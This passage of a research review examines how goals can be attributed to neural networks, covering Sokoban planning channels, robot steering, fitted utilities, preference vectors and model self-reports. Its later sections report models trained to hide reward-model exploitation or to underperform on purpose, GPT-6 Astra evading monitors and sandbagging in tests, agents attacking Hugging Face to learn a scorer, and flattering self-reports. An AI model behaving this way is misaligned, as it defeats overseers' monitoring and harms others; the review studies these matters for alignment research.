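*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) identified a plan representation that predicts a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the mechanism in a similar network. It showed that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of the plan, which researchers can read without probes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

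To check this classification, they erased what the 59 plan channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute this information from the current board, but its solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced the rate by 41.3%.

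Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on probes. They conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that pass the next move to the output had the highest success rate, 99.7%. This result is the least informative about the agent's goal, because almost any policy must have something just before the output that determines the next move.

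The network builds a plan by activating short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and delete it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Two edits support this account. When the researchers forced the activations at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they strengthened the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 20%, the network solved zig-zag levels as large as 25 by 25 squares, though it had previously failed on all those larger than 15 by 15.

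### Whether a plan implies an objective

A network can act on a stored plan without having a mechanism for ranking plans. Suppose each unit in the lookup network on the lamp track stores a whole route, such as "right, right, right", and a later layer reads off the first move. Overwriting the route would redirect the agent, even though the network never compares routes or checks where they end.

The Sokoban network extends several paths, keeps some and deletes others, so something in it must serve as a standard for choosing between them. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the plan channels resemble a learned value function, and that the network is therefore a mesa-optimizer.

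One of their experiments shows how much this standard differs from the training reward. In training, each step reduced the score by 0.1 points, so shorter solutions scored higher. The researchers built a level in which a box could take a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and inserted both routes into the network's activations with two squares missing from each. The network completed both routes and kept the longer one, because its activation was stronger. When three squares were missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short one.

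The network apparently has no variable for route length. It normally takes short routes because the paths for them join up sooner. "Prefer short routes" is therefore a good descriptive objective for its ordinary play, but it predicted the wrong behavior in this experiment. The result comes from one specially built level, though it is what we would expect from the mechanism.

Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. The network does something like a search, but its criterion for selecting paths seems to be spread over the weights that start, extend and suppress them. There is a stronger case that the network has a causally operative objective in the broader sense, because it builds plans backward from the target squares and so uses information about what it has to reach.

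The steering experiments don't test that directly. Whenever Bush and colleagues succeeded in steering the agent, it still got the boxes onto the targets by another route, so the edits changed the means but not the end. A more relevant edit would insert a false target into the activations to see whether the network plans to push a box there, though even this would test only target information.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the network's channels. They also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. Four other networks of the same design had similar plan channels, but networks of a different design may work differently.

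### Changing a robot's actions without changing its goal

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested robot policies in simulation by starting them from identical positions with instructions that each named a different object to pick up. Ten policies followed every instruction from 3.9% of 1,000 starting positions. Choosing objects at random would have achieved 16%, and an agent based on the language model GPT-6 achieved 88% on a smaller sample. The policies moved the same object regardless of the instruction from 68% of the positions. In three of the training tasks, this object was the one handled first in the demonstrations.

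One of these policies, Motus, predicts a short video of the future along with its arm movements. Motus was asked for either a red or a blue block in 80 trials, and 77 of the predicted videos were clear enough to show which block the arm was approaching. The arm later touched that block in all 77 cases, but in 46 of them it was not the block requested. Agreement between a system's prediction and its action is therefore not enough to show that it is pursuing the requested goal.

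Li and colleagues intervened on Motus's representation of the future. They replaced part of it with the corresponding part from a run with the other instruction, keeping the camera images, arm position and random noise the same. They measured how much the joint commands changed and whether the arm's commanded path shifted towards the other block. For the second measure, they took the gripper's distance from the original target minus its distance from the other target. If an edit changes these distances from 100 and 140 mm to 110 and 130 mm, the difference rises from −40 to −20, which counts as a shift of 20 mm towards the other target.

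| Edit | Change in joint commands (radians) | Shift towards the other target (mm) | 95% interval (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | 0.096 | 2.53 | 0.73 to 5.34 |
| Future representation | 0.030 | 0.56 | −0.02 to 1.30 |
| "Understanding" representation, scaled up | 0.080 | 1.33 | −1.56 to 4.05 |
| Future representation, scrambled | 0.003 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.16 |

Replacing the future representation changed the joint commands almost a third as much as a new instruction did. But the interval for the shift towards the other block includes zero, so the experiment did not establish that the edit moved the arm in that direction. The third edit, to a part of the model that Li and colleagues call "understanding", changed the joint commands nearly as much as a new instruction did, but the direction of its average shift is even less certain.

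The direction of the change in actions matters because disturbing almost any activation that feeds into the output will change the actions somehow, whereas inserting a different goal should produce actions that suit it. Li and colleagues found a similar difference when they changed only the colour word in the instruction. The first movement changed well beyond its usual variation in nine of 12 policies, but it headed fully for the named block in only one.

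The experiment is a weak test of whether Motus's representation of the future contains a goal. A swap can transfer a different goal only if the two runs had different goals, and Motus usually approached the same block under both instructions. Among the readable videos, only two comparisons showed the arm approaching different blocks, and both came from the same starting arrangement. In those two, the arm shifted an average of 4.4 mm away from the block in the inserted prediction. The researchers also did not run the edited policy to see which block it would pick up. They say the result doesn't rule out that the future representation influences the goal.

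### Several partly editable variables

The maze and Sokoban experiments did not find that either network stores its objective in just one place. The Sokoban network has 20 channels for box movements alone. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why so many are useful. First, information can move only one square per layer, so copies in several layers spread a plan faster. Second, some channels cover roughly the next ten steps while others cover later ones, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

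The maze network also seems to handle cheese and corner separately. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects without interference. An engineer who edits one of these variables may therefore leave other influences on the agent's destination in place.

This pattern may partly reflect what the method can detect. Both game-playing networks keep a map of the board in their activations, so researchers can see and move the active spot that marks the cheese's position or the next push of a box. A constant preference, like the planner's for the lamp, may not produce such a spot. Failing to find one stored objective in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the network has no stable preference.

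## Preferences fitted to language models

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between any two outcomes they can describe, as many times as they like. That makes it much easier to fit an objective to a language model than to a maze-solving network, whose preferences they can only infer from its moves. But it is harder to find what corresponds to that objective inside the language model, because there is no map of a maze or board to look for in the activations.

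### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The model had to answer "A" or "B". Its answers could vary between runs, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which is a type of random-utility model. It assumes that each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

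P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*.

Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and a kayak over a parrot 69% of the time. If every variance is ½, the denominator is 1. Since Φ(1.0) = 0.84 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the horse's mean utility is 1.0 above the kayak's, and the kayak's is 0.5 above the parrot's. The horse's mean utility is therefore 1.5 above the parrot's, and since Φ(1.5) = 0.93, the model should choose the horse over the parrot 93% of the time. If the model instead chooses the parrot over the horse 70% of the time, its preferences form a cycle, which no set of means and variances can reproduce.

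A good fit is weak evidence with three outcomes but strong evidence with the 500 that Mazeika and colleagues used, because the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 parameters to account for 124,750 possible pairs. To save queries, the team concentrated on pairs that seemed close in utility and on outcomes they had compared less often. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same method on 144 scenarios and queried all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

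### Coherent choices in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger models chose more decisively, and fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. They also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained preference cycles. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

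Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing, including an exchange rate at which GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But coherent choices are evidence only for a descriptive objective. People rank many of these outcomes fairly consistently in their writing, and a model could give coherent answers by predicting what people would say. The researchers themselves suggest that overlapping training data explains why larger models have more similar utilities.

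They also gave a model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict the outcome's fitted utility from the activations. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contain information about an outcome's utility before the model compares it with anything. However, a probe could predict utility by adding up descriptive features, such as whether the outcome involves money or death, and the model may not use the result to choose.

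Finally, Mazeika and colleagues tried to change the utilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each question, a larger language model played six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and chose between two outcomes as each one. The researchers then trained the small model to choose each outcome about as often as the simulated citizens did. On new questions, its agreement with the citizens' majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

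Mazeika and colleagues describe this training as reshaping underlying preferences instead of surface behaviour, but the model may only have learned to answer this kind of question differently. The training rewarded only the right probabilities for the answers "A" and "B", and the new questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the old ones. On open questions, the model's choices matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses its utilities, although most of its choices did not match that option before or after training.

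### Wording, order and incentives

If a fitted utility is a property of the model, it should stay much the same when the researcher asks the questions differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys that measure which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results are stable when the survey design changes, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They report significant limitations and call for systematic robustness checks. They did not study fitted utilities, but fitting a utility also infers values from answers to set questions.

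*Utility Engineering* reports such checks. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated under all these changes. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about close comparisons, because the outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, and the correlation across such a wide range can stay high even when many neighbouring outcomes change places.

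The order of the options mattered in close cases. GPT-4o often chose whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured the second. Mazeika and colleagues argue that "always pick A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and the utilities then predict held-out choices much better. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the model favoured one letter for reasons unrelated to indifference, because it would cancel out that bias too.

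A model's fitted utilities might be stable and still not motivate its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this by giving a model a writing or similar task framed as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether that outcome ranked in the top or bottom third of the model's fitted utilities. Judges compared the two entries in both orders, across 8,400 pairs of prompts. The fitted utilities had predicted more than 85% of held-out choices in each of the 28 combinations of model and subject area, yet the paper reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

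This closely resembles the devaluation tests on rats, since it changes the value of success but not the task. A gap suggests that the utilities describe how a model answers questions about outcomes but do not generally drive its effort. A gap could also arise because the model does not believe in the sponsor or is already doing its best for the low-utility outcome.

### Rewards recovered from trained models

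Another approach is to infer a reward from the text a model writes. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language. They knew the training reward, so they could compare it with the one recovered by inverse reinforcement learning. They looked for a reward function that scores non-toxic text from the trained model well above toxic text from the original one.

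The best recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.38% before any reinforcement learning, 6.71% after training with the true reward and 6.15% after training with the recovered one. When the first round of training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance.

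Even the good results left the reward ambiguous. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of the saved versions had F1 scores (a measure of classification quality) above 0.80, but some of these mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They consider this variety a strength because people's preferences vary too, though it is less helpful for finding out what this particular model is pursuing.

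The accuracy figures also provide little evidence about the trained model's internals. The recovered reward is a linear layer on top of the *original* model's activations, so it would look the same whatever mechanism the trained model used to avoid toxic text. Because the fitting contrasted toxic with non-toxic sentences, some of the accuracy may come from that contrast rather than from anything specific to the trained model.

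*IR³* (2026) makes the connection to behaviour explicit. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by an amount that depends on its reward, so that

reward = ln( probability after training / probability before training ) + a constant for the prompt

If training raises an answer's probability from 5% to 20%, the first term is ln 4, or about 1.39. The method estimates this reward by training a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set whose other answers come from the earlier model. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. The formula also gives a reward for *any* change in a model's probabilities, including one made by adding random noise to its weights. Such a reward can usefully summarize what training changed, but its existence doesn't show that the model computes a reward at run time.

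### Steering a model's preferences

The most direct causal evidence comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices, then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations, which they call the *preference vector*.

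On topics absent from its training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the fitted utilities. A probe on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse. The first probe's score for the same task also changed when the model's preference changed. Adding "You adore cheese" to the prompt raised the score of tasks about cheese, and across such prompts the changes in score closely tracked the changes in the model's choices.

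To test whether the vector influences choice, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other, using 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. At the strongest setting, 6% of the average size of the activations, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Changing the activations for only one task had about half the effect. The researchers settled on the strongest setting after seeing the results, but the effect is too large to be explained by how they picked the setting.

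They also tested six personas described in prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and a character who enjoys cruelty. The vector predicted each persona's utilities better than the default assistant's utilities did, which suggests that it encodes more than the assistant's preferences. However, the correlation for the cruel persona was only 0.24. Steering worked on all six personas and could make the cruel one choose helpful tasks. The results were less consistent for other models and for personas created by fine-tuning.

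| Model and persona | Prediction of preferences | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, default assistant | 0.83 on new topics | Choice moves from 1% to 99% |
| Gemma-3-27B, six prompted personas | Better than the assistant's utilities | Choice moves from 5% to 95% on average |
| Llama-3.1-8B, eleven fine-tuned characters | Better than the assistant's utilities | Not reported |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, default assistant | 0.87 on new topics | At most 6 percentage points at a similar strength and 17 at much greater strengths, in a pilot with ten pairs |
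| Qwen-3.5-122B, fine-tuned sadist | −0.10 with the assistant's vector | Not reported |

The Qwen result shows that a direction can predict choices very well without controlling them, at least with this method of steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when instructions conflicted. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases raised the paper's measure of successful steering only from 0.132 to 0.156, while steering with an average of four other probes raised it to 0.530. The generated text also needs checking, because in one of the paper's settings the automatic score rose to 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

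According to Gilg and colleagues, Lu, Song and Wang derived a similar direction from the value judgements of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used this single axis to control answers about value, sentiment and truth. The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than liking a task, such as whether the model would endorse what it is reading.

It is unclear whether Gemma normally uses this vector to choose. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction from the activations, only 1% to 2% of the model's choices changed, compared with 4% to 25% when they deleted random directions. As with the parasite features, this could mean that the edit works through a route the network doesn't normally use. That is less of a worry here, because the researchers fitted the vector only to predict utilities, not to control choices. They think the choice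 depends on enough other directions for the model to do without this one, and they don't claim that it is the only preference vector.

The vector is closer to an evaluative standard than a stored lamp position is, because it records how favourable an option is. But steering changes the model's evaluation of a task without changing whatever produced that evaluation. Similarly, altering a teacher's marks can change which pupil wins a prize without changing the teacher's idea of a good essay. The vector might also make a task more prominent rather than more attractive, and Gilg and colleagues say they haven't fully ruled this out.

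### Two unknowns at once

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why it is harder to attribute goals to language models than to animals. Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to infer the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. If a hungry mouse runs left, it probably thinks the food is on the left.

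Researchers often know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model. Reducing training loss is an obvious candidate for a drive, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. A model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. A prompt describing a new situation may change what the model believes, or the model may treat the prompt as an instruction to play a role.

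Fitted utilities have this problem. A model that chooses a horse over a kayak as a gift can't use either one. It may be ranking the gifts by some value of its own, or it may believe that the question is about what a typical person would choose. Both possibilities can lead to the same coherent utilities, and asking about more pairs of gifts won't distinguish them. Gilg and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by offering tasks that the model can do, but a preference for one task could still depend on what the model believes the user wants.

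An observer can compare the actions of animals and people with what they communicate. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's actions and communication can't be separated this way in a plain conversation, because everything it does is text. If it prefers *x* in one answer and *y* in another, neither answer is better evidence of its real preference. They suggest studying models that act through software tools, where an observer can see a model delete a file it promised to keep.

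## What language models say about their own goals

Researchers can ask a language model what it is trying to do, but the answer is evidence about what drives the model's behaviour only if the model would probably have answered differently if something else were driving its behaviour. Even a true answer can fail this test. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to say so, without inspecting its own architecture.

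### Three routes to a true answer

Suppose researchers have trained a model to pick the cheapest house on any list, and the model says that it cares most about price. It could have arrived at this answer by any of three routes:

- *Access.* The internal state that makes it pick cheap houses also shapes its answer.
- *Inference from visible behaviour.* It reads its earlier choices in the conversation and draws the conclusion that any reader would.
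- *Repetition.* Its training text said that it, or AI assistants in general, look for low prices.

Asking a model about its goal in a new conversation rules out inference from its earlier choices. If the model is only inferring or repeating an answer, a second model with the same information should identify the goal equally well. The most direct test of access is to change the model's internal state without changing the text. If an engineer edits the activations so that the model would now pick the largest house, a model with access to that state should change its answer from price to size, while one repeating an answer should still give price.

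*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a clear case of inference. The model had to report its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. When the prompt called for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as accurately.

Repetition of trained statements is harder to detect because the model can give the same answer every time. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that a model's denial of having experiences may only show that training taught it to deny them. Likewise, if the developer trained a model to say "My goal is to be helpful," the statement may only show that the model learned to say it.

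### Preferences that researchers trained in

Researchers can check a model's report of its own tendency if they trained that tendency into it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without describing it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) says that these models could then report the tendency with significant accuracy, without any hint in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another result from Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that its code was insecure.

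Plunkett and colleagues asked models for numbers instead of broad labels such as "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary buyers, such as Macbeth, who chose between flats, and Thor, who chose between refrigerators. Each buyer's options differed in the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. If Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and +40 for ceiling height, a flat that scores 1 on both is worth −40 to him. A flat that scores 0 for floor area and 0.5 for ceiling height is worth +20, so he chooses the smaller flat with the lower ceiling if the other three attributes are equal.

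Plunkett and colleagues gave the models 50 choices per buyer but not the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for the buyer.

| Correlation with the weights shown in the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers trained in | 0.84 | 0.87 |
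| Reports of the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The controls are good. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' reports confirm this. The fine-tuned models could not look back at their choices. They were trained to report accurately on half the buyers and tested on the other half, so they had not simply memorised the answers. This training also improved reports about new buyers with untrained preferences, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. That result is weaker evidence, because a model's untrained preferences are probably close to ordinary tastes, which it could guess.

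Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on choices may also have trained the models to describe the matching weights. The choices and the reports would then have a common cause in training, but the reports would not depend on whatever produces the choices at run time. The weights used to judge the reports' accuracy are also a descriptive objective, since the researchers fitted them to choices. The correlation between the reported and fitted weights shows that the reports agree with the behaviour, but the model may not add up weighted attributes at all.

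Other work suggests how a single change to a model could produce both a behaviour and the model's reports of it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) says that Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced a fine-tuned model's self-reports by adding a single vector to its activations, and that Wang and colleagues found that a common fine-tuning method acts much like a constant vector. A vector that pushes a model towards risky choices could also push it to describe itself as risk-seeking. Self-reports got worse when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger, which is a problem for auditors because a hidden goal might well be conditional.

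A goal that lies behind many behaviours may be harder to report than any one of them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of a Llama model different known behaviours. They trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes any of the copies describe what it has learned. They tried the adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to hide that it did so. The model's answers described two of its 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

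Shenoy and colleagues treat those scores as the model's core hidden objective. If they are right, the adapter missed the most important fact, perhaps because it was trained only on copies that each had one behaviour to report. But the model might instead have dozens of separate behaviours and no common goal, in which case there was nothing more to report. One of the 16 behaviours was a bias that nobody had directly trained in, which is some evidence for a common goal. An adapter also changes the model, so, like a powerful probe, it could bring out information that the model doesn't normally use.

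### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own responses, such as whether the next number it gave would be even. As a control, they trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, so one model being more capable does not explain both results. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour raised its score only to about 35%.

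Another test changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a different model's answers. Without any training to predict its new behaviour, GPT-4o made predictions about itself that matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

These results suggest that models can access some information about themselves, but not necessarily about a goal. Binder and colleagues propose that the model internally works out the response it would give and then reads off the requested feature of that response. This process would predict the model's behavior without identifying the reason for it. The lookup network on the lamp track stores no goal, but if it could produce language, it could report in the same way that it would step right from cell 1.

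The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to motive, whether the model would abandon its answer if a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It cites Song and colleagues, who found that a model's judgements about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched another model's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanation of its answer helped outside models predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. But the explanation might help because it reveals the model's mistaken beliefs about the subject rather than its motives.

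### Reports on altered activations

Lindsey tested models' access to their own internal states by changing activations in Anthropic's Claude models. To get an activation pattern for text in capitals, Lindsey used the same kind of subtraction that produced the maze network's cheese vector. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything from which it could have inferred the change. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most effective settings.

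Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to goals. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as access requires. But the claim was wrong about what caused the reply, because Lindsey had supplied the word and the injected state had not produced it.

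Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think models may only be noticing that something is unusual. They could not test the same Claude model, so they used open models and added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often classed the manipulated prompts as injections too. Even with "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, the models failed to tell the two apart. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect an injection but can't identify its content. If so, an observer can't learn from such reports which goal a model has.

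Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so success on those tests is not evidence that models can access their own activations.

They also require that, for a model to introspect, it must represent its own state as its own. A rule that announced an intervention whenever activations passed a certain size would not, they say, be monitoring itself. Attributing goals does not require a condition this strict. A smoke alarm's sound is good evidence of a fire, even though the alarm does not represent itself as detecting smoke.

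### Stated and revealed preferences

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's *stated preferences*, the principles it gives in reply to general questions, from its *revealed preferences*, the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations. *Position* (2026) cites two studies in which the traits that models claimed on questionnaires did not reliably match their behaviour. Some of the mismatch may come from how the questions were asked, since *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that a model's stated preferences depend on how one asks.

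Agreement between a model's self-description and its behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the model might describe itself correctly by describing AI assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) controlled for this across nine behavioural evaluations and models from six developers. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject, and then asked for predictions of those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

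| Basis of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The other models' measured behaviour was a better predictor than any of these, with a correlation of 0.53, and it doesn't require asking the model anything. Frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller models.

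If all models behaved alike, their self-reports could reflect only knowledge of AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. On the three evaluations where this share was largest, the correlations for self-reports made without the test questions were still only −0.11, 0.01 and 0.08. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that the answers became more flattering. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

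These results look much worse than those of Plunkett and colleagues, but the two studies asked about different things. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported preferences that recent fine-tuning had instilled, and fine-tuning may leave an unusually simple trace. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies that came from a model's entire training, which is usually what an auditor has to ask about to learn a deployed model's goals.

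### Reasoning text as a statement of motive

Many models write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning is a form of self-description, but unlike an answer given afterwards, it can help cause the action. Each step becomes part of the model's input for what follows, so researchers can change a step and see whether the action changes. However, a motive can affect the action without appearing in the text.

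*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the first option was the correct answer to every example in the prompt. Models then tended to choose the first option on new questions. A model that justifies such a choice by the facts of the question may give sensible reasoning without mentioning the pattern that influenced it. Plunkett and colleagues note that studies of this kind test whether models mention an influence without being asked, not whether they could report it if asked.

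Developers read models' written reasoning to look for bad motives, but this text may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

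These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If those flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, lower monitorability could explain some of the drop. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

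Investigators still rely on reasoning text when something goes wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) inferred from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and the model's analyses often uncritically reflected the agents' perspective.

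### When a report adds to the behaviour

Let *G* be the claim that a model has a certain goal, *B* everything an observer has seen it do, and *R* its report that it has the goal. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds of *G* by

P(*R* | *G*, *B*) / P(*R* | not *G*, *B*)

A model's report about its goal gives an observer no new evidence if the model inferred the goal from behaviour the observer has also seen, or if it repeats what training taught it to say regardless of its goal. In both cases the report's likelihood ratio is 1. An observer who has not seen the behaviour can still learn from an inferred report, much as they could from another person's summary of that behaviour.

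Models with known, trained-in behaviours allow a rough estimate of how much a model's claim to have a behaviour raises the odds that it does. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. These models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. One such claim would therefore roughly double the odds that a model was trained to underperform, say from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. Ten claims from the same model would not double the odds ten times, because whatever produces one false claim is likely to produce the others.

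An estimate like this applies to a new model only if that model's goal arose in a similar way and the model has no stronger reason to hide it. Training that rewards a model for particular statements about itself weakens the evidence, because the model may then make those statements whatever its goal is. A report is stronger evidence if the model gives it in a fresh conversation and it predicts the model's behaviour better than other models' answers do. It is stronger still if it changes when researchers alter the internal state that drives the behaviour.

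A report that meets none of these conditions can still suggest what to test by intervention, such as whether a representation of price determines which house the model picks.

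## Predicting behaviour in new situations

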